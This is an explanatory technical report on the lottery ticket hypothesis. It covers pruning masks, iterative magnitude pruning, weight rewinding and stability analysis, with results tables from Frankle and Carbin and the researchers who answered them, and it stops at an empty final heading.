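# Sparse subnetworks that train effectively in neural networks

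## What pruning is and what is in dispute

A neural network computes its output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Pruning means deleting some of those weights, usually after training, to make the network smaller and reduce the computation it needs. The practice dates from the late 1980s, and for most of its history engineers treated it as a finishing step. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) also used pruning to study how networks train. It proposed that a large network contains, before any training, a small subnetwork that could have been trained alone to the same accuracy. Researchers still disagree about how generally this holds, what makes such subnetworks trainable, and whether they help explain the success of large networks.

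### Weights and training

Each weight sets the strength of one connection between two units, or neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The symbol θ denotes the full list of weights, and f(x; θ) denotes the network's output on input x. LeNet-300-100, a small network for reading handwritten digits that is used in many pruning experiments, has about 266,000 weights, and the language model Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion.

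Before training, the programmer draws every weight at random from a chosen probability distribution. These starting values, θ₀, are the network's random initialisation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then adjusts the weights over many thousands of steps. At each step, the algorithm takes a random batch of training examples, measures the network's error on them, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After training, researchers measure test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples held back from training. Some papers give the test error instead, which is 100% minus the accuracy.

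### Masks

A mask m is a list of zeros and ones, one entry per weight. The product m ⊙ θ multiplies the mask and the weights θ entry by entry, which sets a weight to zero where the mask is zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The pruned network is f(x; m ⊙ θ). If training continues, the mask stays fixed and the pruned weights stay zero. The most common rule for choosing the mask is magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values.

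Take a layer with three inputs and two neurons, A and B, and so six weights, and let magnitude pruning keep half of them.

| | Weights into A | Weights into B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights, θ₀ | 0.20, −0.40, 0.10 | 0.30, −0.10, −0.20 |
| Trained weights, θ | 0.80, −0.10, 0.30 | 0.05, −0.90, 0.20 |
| Mask, m | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Pruned layer, m ⊙ θ | 0.80, 0, 0.30 | 0, −0.90, 0 |
| Same mask on the starting weights, m ⊙ θ₀ | 0.20, 0, 0.10 | 0, −0.10, 0 |

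For the input (1, 2, 1), the sums at A and B are 0.90 and −1.55 before pruning, and 1.10 and −1.80 after it. The layer still does roughly what it did, and some further training of the three remaining weights can often correct the difference. The last row of the table combines the mask obtained through training with the weight values from before training. Frankle and Carbin asked whether a network in that state can train to full accuracy.

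Some papers report pruning levels as the share of weights removed, and others as the share kept. In *Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025), a "90% sparse" network keeps one weight in ten. Frankle and Carbin instead define the "sparsity" of a mask as the fraction it keeps, so removing three quarters of the weights gives a sparsity of 25%. From here on, this report gives every level as the share of weights remaining, which is the number of ones in m divided by the number of weights. The layer in the example has 50% of its weights remaining.

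### Single weights or whole neurons

The mask in the example is unstructured, meaning that it selects individual weights wherever they lie. Structured pruning instead removes whole neurons or channels. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, a channel is one output map, produced by sliding a small block of weights called a filter across the image. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, score each filter by the sum of its absolute weights and delete those with the lowest scores. On the six-weight layer, the same rule gives A a score of 1.20 and B a score of 1.15, so it removes B, including −0.90, the layer's largest weight by magnitude. This leaves an ordinary layer with one neuron and three weights, and the next layer loses the weights that were applied to B's output.

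Structured and unstructured pruning can both leave 50% of the weights and produce quite different networks. Unstructured pruning can keep the best individual weights. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, expect its accuracy to be the upper limit for structured pruning at the same network size. Its drawback is speed, because scattered zeros don't change the shape of the weight matrices. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, timed versions of Llama-3.1-8B with half of the weights set to zero on Google's TPU chips and found that they ran no faster than the full model. A compromise called 2:4 pruning keeps two weights in every group of four, a pattern that some graphics processors can exploit. Frankle and Carbin used only unstructured pruning, whereas their critics' clearest results come from structured pruning, which accounts for some of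 the apparent disagreement.

### The puzzle before 2018

Trained networks can tolerate a great deal of pruning. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Pool and colleagues (2015) trained a network, deleted every weight below a threshold, retrained the remaining weights starting from their current values, and repeated the cycle. They cut the image classifier AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million (11%), and its error on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1.2 million labelled photographs, barely changed (42.78% before, 42.77% after). VGG-16, another image classifier, became slightly more accurate with 7.5% of its weights remaining, as did LeNet-300-100 with 8%. Pruning this far required retraining, without which AlexNet's accuracy began to drop when about a third of its weights remained, rather than about a tenth.

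Training only a tenth of the weights from the beginning would save computation if a tenth is enough, but pruning researchers advised against it. Han and colleagues wrote that in retraining "it is better to retain the weights from the initial training phase" than to draw new ones, since gradient descent finds a good solution the first time but not after part of the network is reinitialized. Li and colleagues wrote, "Training a pruned model from scratch performs worse than retraining a pruned model", and suspected that networks of small capacity are hard to train. As late as February 2018, *Building Efficient ConvNets using Redundant Feature Pruning* (2018) reported the same result and also suggested that a smaller network "might on its own be difficult to train". Frankle and Carbin began their paper with a version of this finding. They trained randomly chosen sparse subnetworks of small image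 classifiers, and the fewer weights remained, the more slowly the subnetworks learned and the lower the accuracy they reached.

Some of this evidence was weaker than it looked. Li and colleagues' most striking case was ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier from which they had removed whole filters, leaving 86% of its weights. Its error on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, was 6.94% when they retrained it after pruning and 8.69% when they trained it from scratch. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained the same architecture from scratch and got 7.46%, or 6.95% when they allowed as much computation as the large network had used. Their own fine-tuned copy got 7.33%. The original gap probably came more from the training recipe than from any inherent difficulty in training small networks.

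The puzzle has lasted much longer for pruning that removes single weights. Gale and colleagues took the masks that magnitude pruning had produced for ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, and for a translation model, with between 50% and 2% of the weights remaining, and trained the masked networks from scratch. None matched the networks pruned during training. Doubling the training steps helped but did not close the gap, which widened as fewer weights remained. Six years later, Gadhikar and colleagues reported a similar result for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 10% of the weights remaining. Accuracy was 74.68% when a leading method chose the mask and trained the weights together, and 70.6% when they trained the network with that same mask from a fresh random start.

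Xu and colleagues made the same comparison in language models. They trained a model of the Llama-3.1-8B design on 200 billion tokens (word fragments), pruned it to half its weights and retrained it on 50 billion more, then trained the pruned architecture from random weights on all 250 billion. With Wanda, an unstructured pruning method, the pruned model scored slightly higher, averaging 68.1% accuracy over eight tests against 67.2%. When they removed whole layers instead, the model trained from random weights scored higher, 66.2% to 64.4%. The split between unstructured and structured pruning is not clean, since the pruned model also scored higher with FLAP, a structured method that removes channels, by 66.5% to 65.1%. Still, the results broadly agree with the image results that the finer the pruning, the harder it is to match the pruned model by training from random weights. Nittala, Gadhikar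 and colleagues (2026), in *AC/DC on a Budget*, call training phases with all the weights present critical for accuracy, although they could replace the later ones with phases that update only a small part of the missing weights.

### When pruning is too mild to matter

A large network may have so many spare weights that one can delete many weights at random and still train the rest to full accuracy. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) calls the sparsity levels where this works trivial sparsities. Success at a trivial sparsity is not evidence that a particular mask or set of starting weights is good, because a random choice would have done as well.

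The boundary varies widely between networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) located it for two image classifiers on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-20, which has 274,000 weights, sparsity levels are trivial only when more than 80.0% of the weights remain. For a version of VGG-16 with 14.7 million weights, they are trivial whenever more than 16.8% remain. Training VGG-16 from scratch with 20% of its weights therefore shows very little, while the same result on ResNet-20 would be remarkable. Frankle and colleagues found no subnetwork with less than 13.4% of the weights for ResNet-20, or 1.2% for VGG-16, that reached full accuracy by any method they tried, so the informative experiments lie between these lower limits and the boundary.

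### Four claims

People often use "the lottery ticket hypothesis" to mean several claims at once, and can easily take evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

The hypothesis itself is an existence claim. Suppose the full network, trained by SGD from θ₀, does best on a validation set at step j, with test accuracy a. Suppose also that m ⊙ θ₀, trained the same way with the mask m held fixed, does best at step j′, with test accuracy a′. Frankle and Carbin predict that some mask keeps far fewer weights than the full network has and still gives j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

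A further claim is that the subnetwork is trainable because of its starting weights. To test this, researchers keep the mask, draw new random weights and train again. If accuracy falls, the original values mattered. Otherwise, either the pattern of connections was enough or the pruning was too light to test the claim.

A small trainable subnetwork saves computation only if finding it takes less computation than training the large network, and Frankle and Carbin's procedure trains the network 15 or more times. According to *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), this has largely confined the procedure to use as a tool of analysis. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) lists an efficient search near initialisation as an open problem. The difficulty of finding these subnetworks is not evidence that they don't exist. *No Free Prune* (2024) holds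 that any theory of why early pruning fails must also explain how winning tickets can exist yet be hard to find efficiently.

The most ambitious claim is that these subnetworks explain why the full network trains well, since a larger network contains more candidates. Frankle and Carbin offered this as an untested conjecture. Finding such a subnetwork does not prove the claim, because the full network could train well for another reason.

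### Four views

Frankle and Carbin conjecture that winning tickets succeed because their starting weights happen to suit the mask, the data and the training algorithm. They accept the first two claims and hope that winning tickets can be found with little compute.

Frankle himself, with Dziugaite, Roy and Carbin, took a second position. They argue that in larger networks, trainable subnetworks form early in training and need not exist at the start, so the weights that matter are the ones the network has after a short period of training.

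Other researchers leave the weights at their random values and train only the mask. This approach, used in *Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks with randomly initialized, fixed weights* (2020), has reached accuracies close to the state of the art. On this view, some subnetworks perform well without any training of their weights. This differs from the claim that some subnetworks train well, because a subnetwork that performs well untrained does not necessarily train well.

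The sceptics deny that the starting weights are special. Liu and colleagues found that fresh random weights do as well in structured pruning, and concluded that this kind of pruning is valuable for the architecture it finds. Gale and colleagues are sceptical because, in their large networks, the sparse architecture did not train to full accuracy from either the original starting weights or fresh ones.

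| View | Trainable subnetworks exist | Starting weights make them trainable | Cheap to find | Explain why the full network trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky starting weights | Yes, at initialisation | Yes | Hoped for | Conjectured |
| Formed early in training | Yes, but in large networks only after some training | In small networks; in large ones the weights from early training do | Not yet | Left open |
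| Accurate without weight training | Accepts accurate untrained subnetworks instead | Not at issue, since the weights never train | No, the search for the mask is itself training | Left open |
| Starting weights not special | Yes for structured pruning; at scale, not found for unstructured | No | Yes, where a person fixes the small architecture in advance | Doubtful, since a small network often trains well alone |

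## The view that lucky starting weights make a subnetwork trainable

Frankle and Carbin attributed the poor training of sparse networks to their starting weights. They argued that a large network has so many connections that, by chance, some small group starts with values from which gradient descent does well, and that pruning after training reveals this group. They therefore reset the surviving connections to their original random values, and many of the resulting sparse networks trained to full accuracy.

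Frankle and Carbin first tried this on the XOR function, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network with two hidden neurons (neurons between the inputs and the output) can represent XOR perfectly, but gradient descent often fails to find the right weights. Training minimises a measure of error called the loss. In 1,000 runs, two-neuron networks reached zero loss only 17.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% for networks with ten hidden neurons. The researchers then trained ten-neuron networks and removed two neurons per round, resetting the remaining weights to their starting values each time. In 79.4% of trials, both the full network and its last two neurons reached zero loss. This was their only experiment with removing whole neurons, and it is unusually easy to interpret because all two-neuron networks of this kind have the same connections. The improvement over 17.6%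 must therefore come from the starting values.

Ten neurons make five separate pairs, each with its own random starting weights. In the lottery analogy, each pair is a ticket. If a pair trains successfully 17.6% of the time, the chance that at least one of the five would do so is 1 − 0.824⁵, or about 62%, so most ten-neuron networks contain a winning pair. There are 45 pairs if overlapping ones are counted.

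### The hypothesis in exact terms

The first version of Frankle and Carbin's paper claimed that a large network trains successfully because one of its subnetworks drew favourable starting weights. In the version they presented at the ICLR conference in 2019, they hypothesised only that winning tickets exist and made the causal claim a separate conjecture.

In symbols, the hypothesis is that a mask m exists for which

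j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|.

As before, j and a are the full network's best step and its test accuracy there, and j′ and a′ are the subnetwork's. ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask, |θ| is the number of weights in the full network, and ≪ means "much smaller than". To find j, Frankle and Carbin tracked the loss on a validation set, a few thousand examples that they kept out of training. This loss falls at first, then rises as the network begins to overfit, that is, to fit peculiarities of its training examples. They took the lowest point as the moment to stop. When they write that a subnetwork learns faster, they mean that it reaches its lowest validation loss in fewer steps.

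The formula does not set a threshold for "much smaller" or require the starting weights to be special. If the mask removed very few weights, a randomly chosen one would satisfy the formula too. The case for lucky starting weights therefore depends on how far Frankle and Carbin could prune, and on what happened when they changed the weights but kept the mask.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

Their method for finding a winning ticket is iterative magnitude pruning:

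1. Draw random starting weights θ₀, save a copy, and set every entry of the mask to one.
2. Train the network for a fixed number of steps.
3. Take the surviving weights with the smallest absolute values, usually 20% of them, and set their mask entries to zero.
4. Reset the other surviving weights to their saved values in θ₀.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is as small as desired, then train it once more to see how well it does.

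The reset discards everything that training did to the weights, so only the mask carries information from one round to the next. Frankle and Carbin also tried training the surviving weights further between rounds and resetting them only at the end. Resetting every round preserved accuracy and training speed down to smaller network sizes. Ranking weights by final magnitude seems to matter less. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) instead kept the weights whose magnitude had grown most during training, which worked as well or slightly better on the same small networks.

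If each round removes 20% of the surviving weights, the share left after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ, which is 51.2% after 3 rounds, 21.0% after 7 and 3.5% after 15. The paper's figures for LeNet-300-100 are slightly higher because Frankle and Carbin pruned the output layer at half the rate. This layer has only 1,000 of the network's roughly 266,000 weights, and they found that pruning it stopped helping much sooner. The exact number of weights left after n rounds is 265,200 × 0.8ⁿ + 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ.

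| Rounds | Hidden-layer weights left | Output-layer weights left | Weights remaining | Simple estimate, 0.8ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135,782 | 729 | 51.3% | 51.2% |
| 7 | 55,616 | 478 | 21.1% | 21.0% |
| 15 | 9,331 | 206 | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 16 | 7,465 | 185 | 2.9% | 2.8% |

### How well the subnetworks trained

The main experiments used MNIST, a benchmark of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Frankle and Carbin trained LeNet-300-100 for 50,000 steps per round with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Moderate pruning made the network learn faster. The speedup was greatest with 21% of the weights remaining, when the subnetwork reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network and had higher test accuracy at that point. The advantage shrank with further pruning, and at 3.6% remaining, or about 9,500 weights, the subnetwork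 only matched the full network.

When Frankle and Carbin repeated the experiment with larger and smaller hidden layers, the subnetworks fell back to their original network's accuracy at between 9,000 and 15,000 remaining weights in every case, so this number hardly depended on the original network's size. But with the same number of weights remaining, subnetworks from larger networks were more accurate. Frankle and Carbin suggest this may be because a larger network has more subnetworks to choose from and more neurons among which to spread the same number of connections.

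For CIFAR-10 they built three small convolutional networks, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, named after their number of convolutional layers. Each also has two ordinary hidden layers and an output layer. The gains were larger here than on MNIST. The table gives the results at the learning rates they chose for the main experiments. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.)

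| Network | Validation accuracy, full network | Validation accuracy, subnetwork | Reduction in steps to lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 67.6% | 70.9% (3% of weights remaining) | 4.8 times fewer (8.8% remaining) |
| Conv-4 | 74.9% | 78.6% (5.4% remaining) | 4.27 times fewer (11.1% remaining) |
| Conv-6 | 79.1% | 81.5% (9.3% remaining) | 2.61 times fewer (11.9% remaining) |

These numbers are probably slightly too favorable, because Frankle and Carbin chose the learning rate partly by how far the network could shrink without losing accuracy. The gains are not due only to a lack of other protection against overfitting, since they persisted when Frankle and Carbin added dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random neurons during training. Dropout alone raised Conv-6's accuracy to 81.3%, about as much as pruning alone, but dropout and pruning together raised it to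 84.8% with 10.5% of the weights remaining.

Iterative pruning takes many training runs, so they also tried one-shot pruning, which trains the network once, removes all the unwanted weights together and resets the rest. This also finds trainable subnetworks, but not ones as small. In the first version of the paper, which used plain SGD on MNIST, one-shot subnetworks with 25% of the weights learned 38% faster than the full network, and below that size both speed and accuracy declined. Iteratively pruned subnetworks with 9% of the weights learned 39% faster, and those with 2% still learned as fast as the full network. On XOR, one-shot pruning left a pair of neurons that reached zero loss in 65.3% of trials, compared with 79.4% for iterative pruning. Within iterative pruning, removing 40% or more per round gave visibly worse subnetworks than removing 10% or 20%.

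### Redrawing the starting weights

Pruning might simply have found a good pattern of connections, so none of these results shows that the starting weights matter. To test whether they do, Frankle and Carbin kept the masks and redrew the weights from the original distribution.

The networks with new weights did much worse. On LeNet-300-100, their accuracy fell below the full network's when 21.1% of the weights remained (roughly 56,000 weights, after 7 rounds of pruning), whereas the winning tickets' accuracy didn't fall below it until 2.9% remained (roughly 7,700 weights, after 16 rounds). Pruning made the networks with new weights slower to train from the beginning, before it reduced their accuracy. At 21% remaining, the network with new weights took 2.51 times as many steps as the winning ticket to reach its lowest validation loss.

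Frankle and Carbin also trained networks with completely random masks of the same size. On MNIST, these did worse than networks with the pruned mask and new weights, so the pruned mask helped somewhat even without its original weights. Frankle and Carbin suggest that this mask left out connections from the blank edges of the digit images. On the convolutional networks, they found no significant difference between a random mask and one produced by many rounds of training but given new weights.

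They also ruled out some simple explanations of what makes the original weights good. In most layers, the surviving connections tended to have started with larger values, and few began near zero. But drawing new weights from this altered distribution barely helped, so it matters which connection gets which value. Deleting the smallest weights before any training gave worse results than keeping the pruned mask and drawing new weights. The surviving weights also did not start close to their final values, and they moved further during training than the weights that pruning removed. Frankle and Carbin acknowledge that this last result is hard to interpret, because magnitude pruning favours weights that have grown.

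The networks with new weights were still trainable. Except under the heaviest pruning, they also reached 100% accuracy on their training examples, but they took longer than the winning tickets and were less accurate on new examples. The experiment shows that, in these small networks and with this training method, the mask alone does not account for the winning tickets' speed and test accuracy. It does not show which property of the original weights is responsible, or whether those weights would work well with any other mask.

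### Signs, and the fit between mask and weights

Zhou and colleagues used the same four networks to look for what makes the starting weights lucky. They redrew the surviving weights at random, shuffled them within each layer, or replaced each with a constant of random sign. All three treatments damaged training, but all three worked much better when each new weight kept the sign of the original. With the constant, they found no significant difference in performance from the original weights. If this is right, a winning ticket's luck lies only in the signs of its starting weights, which amount to one bit of information per weight.

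In an experiment that fits this account, Frankle and Carbin added random noise to the starting weights of winning tickets. Noise half as large as the typical starting weight hardly affected accuracy, and even with noise three times as large as that weight, the tickets still beat networks with newly drawn weights. For normally distributed weights, the smaller noise leaves about 85% of the signs unchanged and the larger about 60%, compared with 50% for a new draw.

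But signs may not be enough in every setting. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) describes a similar test on weights from step 500 of training. Subnetworks that combined signs from step 500 with magnitudes from step 0 did no better than subnetworks that took both from step 0. Using magnitudes from step 500 and signs from step 0 worked substantially better. By step 2,000, the signs accounted for much more of the benefit. In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) describe signs as crucial for transferring a pruned network's performance to any random initialisation, but they needed a special training method to make the network rely less on its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers.

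Another explanation is that a mask fits the arrangement of neurons in the network it came from. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. Two networks that start from different random weights may therefore learn much the same features but place them in different neurons. A mask from network A keeps the connections that A's neurons need, but the corresponding neurons in network B may be in different positions. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*. They trained both networks in full, matched each neuron in A to the neuron in B that responded most similarly to the training data, and rearranged A's mask to follow the matching. They then trained B's early weights under the rearranged mask.

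For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the weights remaining, A's mask gave 91.15% accuracy with A's weights. With B's weights, it gave 88.68% as it was and 89.38% after rearrangement, so rearranging it recovered about 28% of the lost accuracy. In wider networks, where neurons are easier to match, the rearranged mask came close to the original pairing's accuracy, and on the image classifier VGG11 it nearly closed the gap. A large gap remained on ImageNet, which Adnan and colleagues attributed to imperfect matching. The ResNet-20 results required weights from a little way into training, as neither the original pairing nor the rearranged one worked well from the true starting weights.

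B's weights were an ordinary random draw, and they did better once the mask suited them. Part of the drop in performance in Frankle and Carbin's experiment therefore probably came from pairing new weights with a mask made for the old ones, not from the new weights being worse. Their hypothesis also supports this, since it predicts that random networks in general contain winning tickets. If it is right, good starting weights can't be rare, though the right mask for a given set of them would be.

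The harm from redrawing the weights also depends on the type of network. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, VGG11 and a small vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches. They pruned for 20 rounds, down to about 1.2% of the weights. The original mask with the original weights did best in all three networks. In the two convolutional networks, the same mask with new weights did almost as well, and only the transformer showed a large gap. Kuhn and colleagues suspect that the design of a convolutional network already suits images, while a transformer has to learn more of that structure and so depends more on its starting weights. Frankle and Carbin and their critics later disagreed mainly about whether redrawing the weights does any harm in larger convolutional networks.

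### Limits that Frankle and Carbin saw themselves

The experiments covered only image classification on small benchmarks and found winning tickets only by pruning. Frankle and Carbin wrote that they could not explain why the tickets train well. They also had not shown that a network needs to contain a winning ticket to learn.

Within those bounds, Frankle and Carbin checked their results thoroughly. Frankle recalls in *A Retrospective for "Lessons Learned from The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis"* that NeurIPS rejected their lottery ticket paper in 2018 after reviewers worried that he had picked training settings that happened to work. In response, he and Carbin added some thirty pages of tests with other settings, and the paper won a best paper award at ICLR the next year. They trained more than 3,000 networks for LeNet-300-100 alone. The pattern appeared with Adam, SGD and SGD plus momentum (which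 carries over part of each previous step), and for every spread of starting weights they tried.

Finding these subnetworks takes far more computation than training the full network. Finding the one with 3.6% of the weights required training LeNet-300-100 fifteen times, for 750,000 steps in all, before training the subnetwork itself for another 50,000. The full network needs only 50,000 steps. Frankle calls the methods "gratuitously inefficient". The experiments on the deeper ResNet shortened the standard training schedule to make the repeated runs feasible.

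The most serious limit appeared in their two deeper networks. One was VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. The other was a ResNet-20 that the paper mislabels Resnet-18, as Frankle later admitted. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, iterative pruning found no winning tickets in either network. Subnetworks with their original weights did no better than those with new ones. At a rate of 0.01, the original weights gave an advantage again, but the lower rate made the networks less accurate.

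Frankle and Carbin partly solved this problem with warmup, which starts training at a very low learning rate and raises it gradually. With 10,000 steps of warmup, they found winning tickets in VGG-19 at the full rate of 0.1, with as few as 1.5% of the network's weights. To prune this far, they also had to rank the weights of all convolutional layers together. When they pruned each layer separately, the smallest winning tickets kept 6.9% of the weights, probably because the smallest layers had too few connections left. On the ResNet, 20,000 steps of warmup, out of 30,000 training steps in total, produced winning tickets at a rate of 0.03 but no higher.

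A subnetwork's starting weights can be lucky at one learning rate and ordinary at another, which is awkward for the theory. One plausible reason is that large early steps move the network away from its starting point before the starting values can help much, and warmup delays these steps. Frankle and colleagues later addressed the problem more directly by resetting the surviving weights to values from slightly after the start of training.

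## The view that trainable subnetworks form early in training

Warmup made the original procedure work on two deeper networks, but it changed how they were trained. At standard settings, Frankle and colleagues found no winning tickets in larger image classifiers: ResNet-20 and VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet. They pruned each network, reset the surviving weights to their values at step 0 and trained the result. For comparison, they also trained the same mask with newly drawn weights, and a random mask of the same size.

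| Network | Weights remaining | Full network | Pruned mask, original weights | Pruned mask, new weights | Random mask | Gap to full network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 16.8% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 88.6% | 3.2 |
| VGG-16 | 1.5% | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% | 2.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 30% | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 73.1% | 2.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 30% | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 2.4 |

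The original weights beat new weights by at most 0.3 points, and on the two smaller networks the new weights did slightly better. The mask helped noticeably only on VGG-16, where it beat a random mask by about 1.5 points with either set of weights. Magnitude pruning may still have missed winning tickets that exist at step 0.

### Rewinding

The success of warmup suggested that a high learning rate is harmful only early in training. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) therefore trained the full network for k steps before pruning and saved the resulting weights, θₖ. They then ran iterative magnitude pruning as before, except that each round trained m ⊙ θₖ from step k to the final step, T, and afterwards reset the surviving weights to their values in θₖ instead of θ₀. They call this reset "rewinding".

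With k = 0, this is the original procedure. The revised hypothesis is that, for some k much smaller than T, there is a mask m that keeps far fewer weights than the full network has and lets m ⊙ θₖ reach the full network's accuracy within T − k further steps. This claim is weaker than the original because the full network has to train for k steps first. The weights in θₖ are no longer a random draw, so Frankle and colleagues began calling these subnetworks "matching subnetworks" instead of "winning tickets".

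Rewinding worked for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the network trains for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data. With the weights rewound to epoch 6, iterative pruning found subnetworks that reached full accuracy with 20% of the weights remaining. Subnetworks reset to step 0 lost accuracy as soon as pruning began, as did rewound subnetworks given new random weights. Rewinding to a very late point also reduced accuracy in many cases, which Frankle and colleagues attribute to the subnetwork having too little training time left to recover from pruning.

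### Instability analysis

Something in the network changes during those k steps. To find out what, Frankle and colleagues looked at SGD noise, the randomness that comes from the order of the training examples and from augmentation, the random alteration of images during training. They measured how far this noise affects the outcome:

1. Train a network to step k and make two identical copies.
2. Train both copies to the end, giving each a different data order and different augmentations. Call the results θ¹ and θ².
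3. For 30 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1, build the network with weights αθ¹ + (1 − α)θ² and measure its error.
4. Take the highest error on this line and subtract the average error of the two trained copies.

Writing E for the error, the instability at step k is

max over α of E(αθ¹ + (1 − α)θ²) − ½[E(θ¹) + E(θ²)].

If this averages less than 2 percentage points over nine pairs of runs, the network counts as stable at step k. The two trained copies then have linear mode connectivity, meaning error doesn't rise along the straight line between them.

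A network with only two weights, a and b, shows why the test is informative. Suppose its output is a × b × x and its task is to return x. Any weights whose product is 1 solve the task perfectly. The table gives the squared error for x = 1 along two straight lines from the solution (1, 1), one to (−1, −1) and one to (2, 0.5).

| Share of the way along the line | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
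| a × b, towards (−1, −1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Error | 0 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 | 0 |
| a × b, towards (2, 0.5) | 1 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1 |
| Error | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

All three end points are perfect solutions. The line to (2, 0.5) stays close to a solution throughout, but halfway to (−1, −1) the weights cancel and the network outputs zero. In a real network, a barrier like this means that the two copies settled on different solutions, even if their accuracy is identical.

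ResNet-20 trained from step 0 has a barrier about as high as possible. Its final error is 8.3%, and the error in the middle of the line reaches 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. The instability is therefore about 82 points. If the error had peaked at 9.3%, the instability would have been 1 point, and the network would have counted as stable.

### When networks become stable

Of the unpruned networks, only LeNet-300-100 was stable from the start. The others became stable during training, and the pruned subnetworks generally did so sooner.

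| Network | Full network stable from | Pruned subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 of 63,000 (3%) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16 | step 1,000 of 63,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 of 90 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 of 171 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

These subnetworks have the same share of weights remaining as in the first table. They reached full accuracy at about the rewinding points where they became stable. Subnetworks with random masks or redrawn weights were not stable and did not reach full accuracy at any rewinding point. The same pattern accounts for the earlier successes with altered training. When Frankle and colleagues trained ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with a lower learning rate or with warmup, the pruned subnetworks were both stable and matching from step 0.

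Copies made later have less time to drift apart, but this does not explain why they agree more. When Frankle and colleagues trained the copies for the full 63,000 steps from each k, with the learning-rate schedule restarted, the instability was the same. Copies also become stable well before training is finished. At step 2,000, ResNet-20's test error is still about 25%, and its weights are closer to their starting values than to their final ones. Stable copies still end up with different weights. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the distance between the copies' final weights is more than half the distance the network's weights move during training, yet every network on the line between them has full test accuracy.

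A more sensitive test supports the idea of an unstable early phase but suggests that it has no sharp end. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed SGD noise by giving both copies the same data in the same order, and slightly disturbed the weights of one. In ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start produced a barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and stability kept increasing. Halfway through, only disturbances about a tenth the size of the initial weights produced a barrier. On this evidence, the 2% rule marks one point on a continuous rise in stability. Longer warmup, larger batches and a wider, shallower network all improved stability, but combining longer warmup with the wider network did not remove the barrier at step 0.

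Kwok and colleagues also rearranged the neurons of one copy to line up with the other's, but the barriers remained, so the copies probably differ in more than the order of their neurons. The steady gain in stability seen in image classifiers is not universal, since longer pretraining made later fine-tuning less stable in some language models.

### Three ranges of sparsity

Frankle and colleagues repeated the analysis of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at many levels of pruning and divided the levels into three ranges.

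| Range | What reaches full accuracy | ResNet-20, weights remaining | VGG-16, weights remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Even randomly pruned subnetworks | More than 80.0% | More than 16.8% |
| II | Only subnetworks from iterative magnitude pruning | 80.0% to 13.4% | 16.8% to 1.2% |
| III | No subnetwork they found | Less than 13.4% | Less than 1.2% |

Subnetworks become stable and reach full accuracy at about the same rewinding step in only part of range II, where 51.2% to 13.4% of the weights remain for ResNet-20 and 6.9% to 1.5% for VGG-16. In range III, error still falls when they become stable, but not far enough to match the full network.

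The effect of pruning on stability also depends on how the mask is chosen. With magnitude pruning, moderately sparse networks become stable earlier than the full network, and only extreme sparsity delays stability again. Random pruning delays stability more as sparsity increases, until the network never becomes stable. Sparsity alone therefore can't explain why the good subnetworks become stable early.

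### What the mask carries

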